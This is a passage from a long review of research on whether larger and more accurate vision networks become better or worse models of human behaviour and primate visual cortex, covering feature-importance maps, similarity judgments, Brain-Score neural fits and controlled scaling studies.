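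### Whether gradient maps show what a network uses

A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change in a pixel, which can be misleading. Suppose a network's score for "dog" rises with the contrast of the dog's ear up to a certain level and then stays constant. In a photograph where the ear's contrast is above that level, the gradient at the ear is zero, even though covering the ear would lower the score. Shrinking the map wouldn't correct this error, because it isn't random.

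Serre said in his talk that all his results are robust to the choice of map method, but he gave no figures. His group's earlier work shows that at least the level of alignment depends heavily on the method. Linsley and colleagues made three kinds of map for VGG16, an older CNN, in the Clicktionary study, and Fel and colleagues later made two kinds for a ViT.

| Network | Type of map | Correlation with human maps |
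|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Relevance propagation | 0.33 |
| VGG16 | Class activation | 0.06–0.10 |
| VGG16 | Sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |
| ViT | Attention | 0.39 |
| ViT | Gradient | about 0.19 |

Relevance propagation traces the final score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Class activation maps show where in the image the network finds features of the category. Gradient maps are a form of sensitivity analysis. Attention maps show which patches a transformer draws information from. The last figure is a plain correlation, converted from 28.7% of the ceiling.

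The VGG16 rows are all for one network on the same kind of photographs, so their results differ because of the method. Depending on the map, one could conclude that VGG16 relies on some of the same parts of an image as people do, or on almost none of them.

This doesn't refute the claim of robustness, because a trend can hold under a different method even if every score changes. But the ViT results suggest that part of the decline could come from the method, if gradient maps understate the alignment of transformers in general and transformers are over-represented among the most accurate networks. Attention maps can't settle the question, because CNNs don't have them and because a network may take information from a patch without its answer depending on it. Fel and colleagues chose gradients because they could apply them to all 84 networks in the same way without adjusting any settings. That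 is a reasonable basis for comparison as long as the maps are about equally faithful for every network.

A more direct check would be to cover the regions each map marks as important and measure how much accuracy the network loses. If large networks lost less accuracy than small ones, their maps would be less trustworthy, and a decline in the maps' alignment would mean little.

### Whether clicks show what people use

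The human maps have a similar problem. A ClickMe player already knows the answer and is choosing what to show someone else. Under time pressure, the best choice is a distinctive part such as a face, so players have little reason to show the background. But in ordinary viewing, people may well use the sea around a shark or the road under a car. The maps could therefore understate how much people rely on context, which would make networks that use it look less human than they are.

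Other measures of what people find important give quite different maps. In a third round of Clicktionary, the players' maps correlated at only 0.14 with saliency maps from people looking at the same photographs. Linsley and colleagues see this as an advantage, because saliency maps come from passive viewing and the game rewards recognition. That seems a fair reason to prefer clicks to eye movements for this purpose, but the comparison still depends on one kind of human data, which Serre's group collected for all three tests.

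The small number of players per photograph is easier to fix. Serre said in 2025 that a new round of ClickMe had already attracted twice as many participants and covered about 99% of ImageNet.

### Accuracy, size and the ImageNet background

Fel and colleagues describe their work as the first demonstration that scaling networks has produced worse models of human vision. However, like Serre's graphs, it compares how well networks model human vision with their accuracy, not their size. The 50 CNNs trained only on ImageNet all used the same training photographs, so more training data can't explain any differences among them.

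ImageNet may explain part of the decline. A network can gain accuracy from telltale backgrounds and from patterns in how the images were labelled, neither of which would show up much in the ClickMe maps. Once a network recognises most objects, such cues may be among the few ways left to improve its score. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the latest gains in accuracy may partly reflect these shortcuts. Linsley and colleagues give the example of ViTs whose maps highlight watermarks and backgrounds.

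If this explanation is right, the misalignment is real but comes from learning what works on ImageNet, and a larger network trained on other pictures might not show it. The 2025 collection can't test this well because all of its networks, including those first trained on huge web datasets, had their final training on ImageNet and could have learned its shortcuts.

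## Similarity judgments and recordings from the brain

Researchers also compare a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for each picture, with people's similarity judgments and with brain recordings. Unlike error patterns and feature importance maps, these comparisons don't use the label that the network gives to a picture. Depending on the study, more accurate networks match these data better, worse, or about as well as less accurate ones.

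### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million of these choices from 5,301 people online. The pictures came from THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used the choices to test a wide range of networks.

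They took each network's representations from one of its last layers and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists of numbers for two pictures, and a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries. |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other. The two most similar pictures form a pair, and the third is the network's odd one out.

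Suppose a network represents each picture with only two numbers: (3, 1) for a cat, (2, 2) for a dog and (0, 4) for a candelabra. The cosine similarity is 0.89 for cat and dog, 0.71 for dog and candelabra, and 0.32 for cat and candelabra. The cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the odd one out, and almost anyone would choose it too. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

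Other triplets have no obvious answer. Given a knife, a table and a candelabra, one person may leave out the table because the other two are metal, and another may leave out the knife because the other two are furnishings. To measure this disagreement, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated that even a perfect model would match an individual's choice only 67.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

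### Training data and objective

The table gives some of Muttenthaler and colleagues' results as percentages. The last column gives the score after an extra fitting step, described below. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories.

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out score | Score after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
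| ResNet-50, standard training | ImageNet | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | ImageNet | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Small ViT | ImageNet | 72.2 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Small ViT | ImageNet-21K | 72.9 | 46.2 | 56.6 |
| CLIP, large ViT | 400 million with captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G | about 3 billion | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy barely correlated with the odd-one-out score (0.099). To check whether the task itself was the reason, the researchers built triplets with a correct answer, using two pictures from one broad group, such as vehicles, and one from another. The score on these triplets correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.70. Better classifiers are better at finding the odd one out when the answer depends on the object's category, but not at predicting what people will choose.

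The number of parameters made no difference either, and architecture made very little. Inception-v1 and NASNet-L, two CNNs trained with the same objective, scored 50.4% and 51.7%, although NASNet-L was seven percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. The training objective, the quantity minimised during training, mattered much more. A ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, which teaches the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label, scored 45.8%. One trained with cosine softmax scored 52.8% with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. Cosine softmax scores labels by the angle between vectors, as does the odd-one-out calculation, which may explain part of its advantage.

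Training data mattered too. The small ViT gained six points from the larger image set, with hardly any change in ImageNet accuracy.

The extra fitting step tests whether a network contains the information that people use but weights it wrongly. For each network, the researchers fitted a linear transformation, which stretches and mixes the numbers in the representation so that the network's choices match people's as closely as possible. They then tested the transformation on objects left out of the fitting.

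This step reverses some of the rankings. CLIP scored nearly four points below AlexNet, a much older and less accurate model, before fitting and nearly seven points above it afterwards.

More data seems to help only up to a point. After fitting, the image–text models and ViT-G all scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the image–text models' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that even larger training sets won't close the remaining gap of about six points. This seems reasonable, although the models also differ in other ways.

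The results held for two smaller data sets, in which 20 people each arranged over a hundred pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Agreement between networks and people also depended on what the pictures showed. Networks represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people less well on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet.

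### Judgments of small distortions

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, studied a different kind of similarity. People saw a small patch of a photograph and two versions of it damaged by, for example, blur, noise or compression, and chose the version closer to the original. A network's choice is the version whose representation differs less from the original's, with the differences added up over several layers.

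The score for each patch is the share of people who chose the same version as the network. If four out of five people chose the first version, the network gets 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the other. Because people disagree, the best possible average is 73.9 out of 100. An untrained network with random weights gets 64.3, so the useful range is narrow.

Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, varying the depth, width, length of training and several other settings. The score first rose with ImageNet accuracy and then fell, peaking in networks that were only 20% to 40% accurate on the shrunken photographs. In one series, a ResNet with six layers scored 69.1. ResNet-18 was 52.0% accurate and scored 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5 was 66.3% accurate and scored 67.2. None of the modern networks with standard settings did as well as AlexNet,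 which scored 68.9.

This is better evidence about the effect of size than a comparison of published models, because the researchers trained the networks themselves on the same photographs and varied one setting at a time. Beyond a fairly low optimum, making a network deeper or wider lowered its score. Training a network of fixed size for longer also lowered it. Greater size and longer training probably both lower the score because they make the network fit ImageNet more closely.

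The fall is also small. It is 1.9 points from the six-layer ResNet to EfficientNet-B5, about a fifth of the gap between an untrained network's score and the best possible one.

Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's score and its sensitivity to distortion. They were testing an obvious explanation, that a good classifier learns to ignore blur and noise because these don't change what the object is, and so loses information about the differences that people were judging. They leave the cause open.

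### Learning a new rule from pictures

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks in which people used similarity to learn. In one, 91 people saw 120 pictures one at a time and gave each to one of two cartoon dinosaurs. Feedback after each choice let them work out which dinosaur liked what, which depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-like the object was. In the other task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures, and the reward depended on one of the same three properties.

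The researchers tested 86 networks, including some that process only text. For each participant and network, they trained a linear model on the network's representations of the pictures the participant had already seen, then used its estimate for the next picture to predict the participant's next choice. Among networks that process images, those with more parameters predicted people's choices better (a rank correlation of 0.48), as did those trained on more images (0.52). Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second.

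The correlation with size is hard to interpret because the CLIP models also had the largest training sets and learned from text. Demircan and colleagues partly separated these factors using models that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million images. At every size, the models trained with captions predicted people better than those trained on images alone. Text therefore seems to help in itself, though a caption also adds information that the picture doesn't provide.

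Another difficulty is that people soon got most of the answers right. A network whose representations make the rule easy to learn will also get them right, and that alone will make it predict people well. Error consistency has the opposite problem, because greater accuracy can automatically lower the score. Shared accuracy can't explain everything, though, because in the first task 16 of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the rule did. Those networks must have captured some of the ways people departed from the rule.

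### Why the three studies differ

| Study | What people did | Relation to ImageNet accuracy | Relation to number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Compared damaged patches | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Picked the odd object out | Almost none | None |
| Demircan and colleagues | Learned a rule from pictures | Not the main comparison | Rises |

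The first task concerns fine visual detail, and the other two mostly concern what the objects are. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that the middle layers of small networks best match judgments of distortion, whereas the last layers best match odd-one-out choices. Training for classification shapes the last layers most directly, so one wouldn't expect the two measures to change together.

Demircan and colleagues suggest that size mattered in their study because their tasks were more demanding. The difference could also come from their choice of networks, or from the linear model they trained on each representation, which resembles Muttenthaler and colleagues' fitting step. Neither group trained its own networks at different sizes, so it's hard to choose between these explanations.

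Demircan and colleagues also compared their results with other measures of alignment. Networks that predicted choices well in the learning tasks tended to do well on the odd-one-out task (a correlation of 0.54), but their feature importance maps tended to be less like the ClickMe maps (−0.43). So networks that group objects more like people do can still differ more from people in which pixels affect their answers.

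### Predicting neurons from a network

The other way to test representations is to compare them with activity in the brain. Researchers show a monkey a set of pictures and record how strongly each neuron in the IT cortex responds. They then put the same pictures through a network and record the activity of its units. No unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so they look for a weighted sum of units that reproduces the neuron's responses:

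predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activities of the units in one layer, and w₁ to wₙ and b are numbers that the researchers fit to the recordings. A layer can have many thousands of units, far more than there are pictures, so an unrestricted fit could reproduce the recordings perfectly and still predict responses to new pictures poorly. Brain-Score therefore combines the units' activities into a small number of values before fitting the weights.

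The researchers then predict the neuron's responses to pictures that they left out of the fitting:

score = correlation(predicted, recorded) / noise ceiling

The noise ceiling here reflects how much a neuron's response to the same picture varies. The researchers take the median over neurons, repeat the procedure for every layer and keep the best layer's score.

In the years after AlexNet, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of IT neurons unusually well. Linsley and colleagues (2025) recount that a network trained only for classification matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. Many researchers took this as support for the theory that the visual system evolved for fast object recognition. In early Brain-Score results, a network's ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with how well it predicted IT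 responses, although the relationship was weaker among the best models.

### The fall in neural fit

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, plotted the published scores of 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score. Among recent networks, the more accurate ones predicted the neurons less well, a reversal of the earlier relationship.

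They then tested 135 networks on different recordings, from 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in another. Each monkey saw 14 colour photographs, none of which were shown to the other. The monkeys looked at many different points in each photograph, so the same neurons responded to one part of it after another. This produced a map of the parts that made the neurons fire. To score a network, the researchers fitted it to the responses to all but one photograph and used it to predict the map for the remaining one.

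The decline appeared in both monkeys. Training without labels or against adversarial attacks made no difference. The maps suggested that the fit was poor because the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces, whereas the best-matching units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Linsley and colleagues improved the fit by also training networks on ClickMe maps.

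In 2025, Linsley and colleagues found that Brain-Score results peaked at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. The best networks at that level explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks scored lower. The team found a similar pattern when they tested a larger collection of networks on recordings of the 2023 type. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed to run on phones.

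That example shows a lack of progress more than a decline. In a similar example from the 2023 paper, a network with 84.9% accuracy only equalled one with 74.3%. The case for a decline depends on the networks in between, which did better than both EVA-02 and MobileNetV3. As with the ClickMe results, the published trend lines follow the Pareto frontier, which by construction slopes downwards beyond its peak.

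In the 2025 analysis of variance, neither the number of parameters nor the diversity of the training data explained the differences among the more accurate networks, so the analysis provides no evidence that scale caused the fall. Linsley and colleagues still write that the scale-up to human-level performance "has come at the cost of modeling biology", which goes further than their analysis supports.

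A decline can also occur without any increase in training data. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* examined 43 networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Its method reads a category decision from each system's activity and tests whether the two decisions lean the same way on the same images. Agreement between networks and monkeys averaged 0.29, generally lower than agreement between monkeys, and it was lower for the more accurate networks. Because the method does not fit units to neurons, this result makes it less likely that the decline is a side effect of how Brain-Score fits its weights.

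According to Demircan and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues (2024) found no consistent relationship between a network's number of parameters and how well it matched activity in the human visual cortex.

### Few monkeys, few pictures and faces

Fourteen photographs is a very small sample. The monkeys looked at many places in each one, which produced many data points, but neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other. If a network happens to represent one photograph badly, its score could drop a lot. The decline also appeared in the second monkey with a different set of photographs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

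The choice of neurons may matter more. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 recordings came from face patches, areas of the IT cortex that respond strongly to faces. ImageNet has no category for faces or people, although many of its photographs contain them. A network might therefore get better at classifying ImageNet by discarding details of faces, which would lower its score on these neurons without making it a worse model of how monkeys recognise other objects.

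The researchers reply that the neurons also responded to other things, and that the decline appeared in the Brain-Score recordings, which came from neurons selective for objects. This is a fairly good answer, but Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues point out in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that Brain-Score's IT results came from only three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Including the two monkeys in the 2023 study, the evidence for the decline on these benchmarks comes from about five animals.

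Bowers and colleagues also show that a network's rank can depend heavily on which recordings are used. One version of MobileNet scored 0.783 on a set of recordings from V1, the first stage of the visual cortex, and ranked in the top ten, but it scored 0.245 on another set from V1 and ranked outside the top 110. Because this example concerns V1, it doesn't directly undermine the IT results, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between networks on any single benchmark.

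### Prediction without a shared mechanism

Bowers and colleagues make the more basic objection that a network could predict the activity of neurons well while working quite differently from the brain. Similarly, a digital clock predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands perfectly, but it has no gears.

Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that indicated the category, so a network could learn to classify from the patch and ignore the object. They then measured how different the network's responses were for every pair of pictures, did the same for neurons in the monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, and correlated the two sets of differences. For some arrangements of the patches, the network matched the neurons as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

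In the arrangements that worked, the distances between patches followed the differences between categories in the monkey data. This shows that a network with an absurd strategy can get a high score, but not that this is likely to happen by accident. Bowers and colleagues also mention unpublished results in which similar patches raised scores on Brain-Score's method.

The weighted sum is also a problem because it is so flexible. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* found that networks with quite different architectures matched human brain responses about equally well once trained and fitted. Bowers and colleagues note that even untrained networks can do fairly well. They cite Elmoznino and Bonner, who found that networks predicted responses in the visual cortex better if their representations varied along more independent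 dimensions. A network with more dimensions gives the weighted sum more to combine, whether or not those dimensions resemble the brain's.

This objection applies to the fall as well as to the earlier rise. A worse fit is weak evidence that a network doesn't work like a brain, just as a good fit is weak evidence that it does. Highly accurate classifiers might compress their representations into fewer dimensions, keeping what separates the 1,000 labels and losing the rest. Their scores could then fall because the weighted sum has fewer dimensions to combine. But Brain-Score uses the best layer of each network, and an earlier layer might not be compressed. Conwell and colleagues also found no link between dimensionality and fit in the human data.

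Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of the images, such as texture, and test whether the model's responses change as people's do. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a related experiment. Researchers used several leading models to generate series of images meant to control how strongly neurons fired, then showed the images to monkeys. The experiment revealed differences between models that had seemed about equally good at predicting brain activity.

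### Texture in the visual cortex

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and human visual processing to texture. It also notes that better object recognition doesn't reliably make a network better at predicting neural responses.

Earlier findings make this plausible. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports that the IT cortex of macaques is biased towards texture, based on responses to new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite an experiment by Jagadeesh and Gardner in which neither networks nor human brain activity distinguished natural pictures from artificial ones with the same features scrambled. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so later stages of processing presumably recover the arrangement of the parts.

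If this account is right, neural fit may have fallen because the largest vision transformers rely much more on shape than the CNNs of 2018 did. Relying on shape could make a network's answers more like people's while making its activity less like the texture-based activity in their visual cortex. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would fit with the fact that CORnet-S led Brain-Score while being strongly biased towards texture.

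*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well CNNs capture what people see in textures, using which filters respond together, as style transfer does. CNNs with higher Brain-Scores did not have more human-like texture representations, which is harder to reconcile with the texture account. The texture information that helps to predict neurons' responses may therefore differ from the information that determines how a texture looks to people.

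### Convergence and prediction in reverse

Some researchers expect larger networks to become more like brains. Huh and colleagues hypothesised in 2024 that networks trained on large and diverse data should converge on the same representations, because a detailed enough sample of the world is compatible with only one way of organising it (explained in Mineault, 2026, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*). They speculate that the brain's visual representations are another instance of this convergence.

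Some evidence suggests that vision networks share a common core of dimensions. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* looked for dimensions that recur across 162 networks. The more of these shared dimensions a network had, the better it predicted IT activity (a correlation of 0.74). But the shared dimensions appeared across architectures, training objectives and data sets, so the correlation doesn't show that making a network larger brings it closer to the brain.

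A network may capture everything in the IT responses and also have many features they lack, which the usual score doesn't penalise. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested for this by also predicting network units from neurons. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026) describes their experiment, which used recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The networks predicted the neurons reasonably well, but many of the networks' features couldn't be predicted from the neurons. Each monkey's neurons predicted the other's, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from the method.

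Increasing a network's capacity improved its predictions of the neurons' responses but made the network harder to predict from those responses. This suggests that larger networks add features with no counterpart in the recordings. Some of those features may exist in the monkey brain outside the 288 recorded sites, or may appear only with other images, but each monkey's recordings had the same limits and still predicted the other's. On this evidence, a larger network can predict the IT cortex better while having less in common with it, and Brain-Score's usual method would detect only the better prediction.

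## Models trained at controlled sizes

EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 predict the responses of IT neurons about equally well, although EVA-02 is by far the better classifier. EVA-02 is much larger, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size, because other differences could also have raised or lowered its neural prediction score. EVA-02 is a transformer rather than a CNN, was trained on many more images by a different method, uses larger input images, and came out four years later, when developers knew more training techniques.

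Every collection of released models has this problem. The 135 networks that Linsley and colleagues tested in 2023 included 62 CNNs trained only on ImageNet, 25 vision transformers, 23 networks trained on extra data, 10 trained without labels and 15 trained to withstand noise or attacks. Brain-Score is even harder to interpret. Linsley and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that people submit models to it under pseudonyms, and outsiders may not know how a model was trained. Statistical methods can separate the effect of size from that of data only if the collection contains enough exceptions, such as huge networks trained on few images, which developers have little reason to release.

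A partial remedy is to compare released models that differ in only one respect. Among models trained on images with text, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) identifies 11 groups in which only the size of the image-processing transformer varies and seven in which only the training data vary. Larger models were more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, but they weren't reliably better on the groups of images that models handle worst. The amount of training data predicted success on those images more consistently. Training the networks oneself is a more thorough remedy.

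### Six hundred networks trained from scratch

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained over 600 networks for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They used ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs, AlexNet and CORnet-S. They also built 33 modified versions of ResNet-18 to vary size more finely, with widths from a sixteenth of the normal width to four times it.

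Gokce and Schrimpf trained networks on ImageNet and on EcoSet, a collection of over 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects people encounter. They used each full set and subsets with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category. Most networks had the same training recipe, but the ConvNeXts and ViTs had their developers' own recipes, so comparisons within a family are better controlled than comparisons between families.

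Gokce and Schrimpf took the brain and behaviour tests from Brain-Score. The tests for V1 and the stage after it, V2, use recordings of 205 neurons responding to 315 images of textures. Those for V4, an intermediate stage, and IT use recordings from 256 electrodes of responses to 2,560 images. They fitted each network to the recordings in the usual way, using 90% of the images for fitting and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times. They expressed every score as a share of the highest possible score.

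The behavioural test uses the object choices that Rajalingham and colleagues collected from primates for their 2018 study. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a simple classifier on each network's activity for 2,160 labelled images and ran it on 240 others. The score is the correlation between the network's and the primates' patterns of confusions on those 240 images.

For each brain region, the researchers picked the network layer that best matched the recordings and then scored it on those same recordings, which could inflate the networks' scores. But when they tested a varied set of models on Brain-Score's unpublished data, the results agreed almost perfectly with their own.

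### The two scaling laws

Gokce and Schrimpf described the results with a formula much like the one for adversarial training. If S is the alignment score, the gap between S and a perfect score of 1 depends on the training compute C:

1 − S = E + A·C^(−α)

As in that formula, E is what scaling can't remove. With C in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, the fitted laws are:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

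neural: S = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)

At C = 10⁶, or 10¹⁹ operations, C^(−0.06) is about 0.44. Multiplying by 1.4 gives a gap of 0.61 and therefore a behavioural score of 0.39. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of compute.

| C | Operations | Behavioural score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10⁶ | 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10⁸ | 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
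| 10¹⁰ | 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

As compute (C) increases from 10⁶ to 10⁸, the behavioural score rises by 0.15 and the neural score by only 0.03. The neural score approaches its limit quickly, since each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the remaining distance, but that limit is less than half of a perfect score.

Behavioural alignment has no such limit in the formula, but it improves very slowly. The gap shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.06), so halving it takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much compute. A behavioural score of 0.9 would take around 10³² operations, a hundred times what Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for human-level resistance to adversarial attacks. So even if the law holds, nobody will reach near-perfect alignment by scaling these networks.

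### How far the behavioural law can be trusted

The prediction of perfect behavioural alignment came from the data. Gokce and Schrimpf let the fitting procedure choose E, and it chose practically zero. But the data can't fix E very precisely when the score changes this slowly. Consider a curve that levels off at 0.8:

S = 0.8 − 1.4·C^(−0.09)

Between C = 10⁴ and 10⁸, the alternative curve stays within 0.01 of the published one, a difference that would be hard to see because the networks vary by more than that. The two curves have different limits, however, so the rise in behavioural alignment is much better established than the level at which it ends.

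Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their scaling laws may not hold outside the range they tested. The largest standard networks in their study have about 300 million parameters, around a seventieth as many as ViT-22B, which was trained on a dataset thousands of times larger than ImageNet.

Another problem is that some of the rise in the behavioural score must come from the networks learning the task. The score rose closely with accuracy on ImageNet and EcoSet, and it was almost zero for untrained networks. A network that can barely recognise anything gives nearly random answers, which can't correlate with human confusions. By contrast, greater accuracy can keep error consistency low, which could partly explain why Gokce and Schrimpf found steady improvement while Li and colleagues found none among the newest models.

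All the behavioural evidence also comes from a single set of 240 images. It does not cover shape bias, feature importance maps or responses to adversarial images, so a network could keep improving on this test while getting worse on any of those.

### More images, more parameters

To separate the effects of data and model size, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a second formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training samples, D, as in the law for adversarial training. They calculated from it that the best way to use more compute, C, is to increase D as C^0.7 and N as C^0.3. Ten times the compute would then mean about five times as many training samples and twice as many parameters. When they scaled only the number of parameters and trained on all the images, the fitted curve levelled off at 0.44. When they scaled only the data, it levelled off at 0.46 for ImageNet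 and 0.48 for EcoSet.

These limits are close together, and longer training may explain part of the advantage of more data. Most networks went through their training images 100 times, however many images there were, so a network with 300 images per category had 300 times as many weight updates as a network with one. This design can't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

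The number of training images is an incomplete measure of scale, because the kind of images also affected alignment. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNet-18 on several collections besides ImageNet and EcoSet. The curves from those two datasets predicted alignment well for a collection of about 11 million photographs in over 10,000 categories. Networks trained on 1.8 million photographs of places fell below the curves, and training on 1.2 million images of handwritten digits hardly improved alignment.

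Architecture mattered mainly when data were scarce. ResNets and EfficientNets matched the neurons fairly well even before training, so part of their score comes from convolution itself. ViTs and ConvNeXts started with lower scores and needed many more images to catch up, but all the families eventually reached similar scores. CORnet-S, which feeds activity back through its layers as the brain does, had an early advantage that also faded.

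When models were trained without labels, behavioural scores again rose while neural scores levelled off. A short period of adversarial training raised alignment, but only by about as much as the existing curves predicted for the extra compute.

The gains from compute were largest for behaviour, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. The plateau probably looks flatter in a neural score averaged over regions than in the score for IT alone, because the average includes V1 and V2, where training makes little difference.

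### A plateau and a decline

Linsley and colleagues cite this study when they introduce the decline in neural alignment, and Gokce and Schrimpf call their own result consistent with Linsley's. But scores level off in one result and fall in the other. The difference matters to a neuroscientist because a larger network only wastes compute if scores level off, but is a worse model than a smaller one if they fall.

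Gokce and Schrimpf used the same IT data set that Linsley and colleagues discuss in their 2025 analysis of Brain-Score, so the recordings can't explain the difference, at least for IT. Part of the difference probably comes from what each group plotted the scores against. Gokce and Schrimpf also scored 94 released models, including versions of CLIP and of DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained without labels), and plotted the scores against the number of parameters. Neural alignment levelled off, as it had in their own networks. Linsley and colleagues plotted released models against ImageNet accuracy and found that alignment fell as accuracy rose. Both results could be right if the fall comes from something that raises accuracy without adding parameters. That would also fit the finding that parameter counts didn't explain the differences among Linsley's more accurate networks.

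Linsley and colleagues' trend lines follow the Pareto frontier, whereas Gokce and Schrimpf fitted theirs to networks in general. Gokce and Schrimpf's formula can rise towards a limit but can't then fall, so a slight decline among the largest networks would look like a plateau.

Because Gokce and Schrimpf mostly kept the training recipe fixed, they left out many of the methods developers use to gain the last few points of accuracy. If those methods cause the decline, the networks in their study wouldn't show it. A controlled design can attribute a change to size or data within the range it covers, but it may leave out the networks that worry people most. A survey covers those networks and can show that the models in actual use have become less like the brain, but not why.

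On present evidence, adding parameters and images of the usual kind eventually stops improving neural alignment. A controlled study can detect a decline with size, as Kumar and colleagues' study did for judgments of small distortions.

### Control at a larger scale

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, extended the controlled approach to much larger training sets. They trained four versions of DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, from scratch on the same 1.7 billion images for the same number of steps. They then used each version to predict the brain activity of eight people who had viewed thousands of natural scenes in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen.

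| Version | Parameters | Average correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The correlations are low because they average over many small volumes of brain tissue. The best single volume reached about 0.45 with the full DINOv3 model. The number of parameters roughly quadruples at each step in the table, but the gain shrinks from 0.005 to 0.002. Alignment seems to be approaching a plateau, although Raugel and colleagues emphasise that it rose consistently with size. Most of the improvement was in regions far from the early visual cortex, including parts of the prefrontal cortex.

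Raugel and colleagues give an average of about 0.09 for a fifth model, the full DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters and trained for longer. That is lower than the smallest version's score. They don't compare the two figures, and the averages may cover different parts of the brain, so this isn't good evidence of a decline, but it leaves the trend above 1.1 billion parameters uncertain.

In a separate comparison, three networks of the same design each learned from 10 million images, but one saw ordinary photographs, one satellite images and one microscope pictures of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs scored highest, even in V1. The study didn't test behaviour, so it can't confirm that behaviour and neural activity respond differently to scale.

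### One design, different training

*On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) follows CLIP through its training, which isolates the effect of training length because the model's size and design stay fixed. CLIP's agreement with low-level human perception peaked early in training and then declined, while its preference shifted from texture towards shape. More training can thus make a model more human-like on one measure and less so on another.

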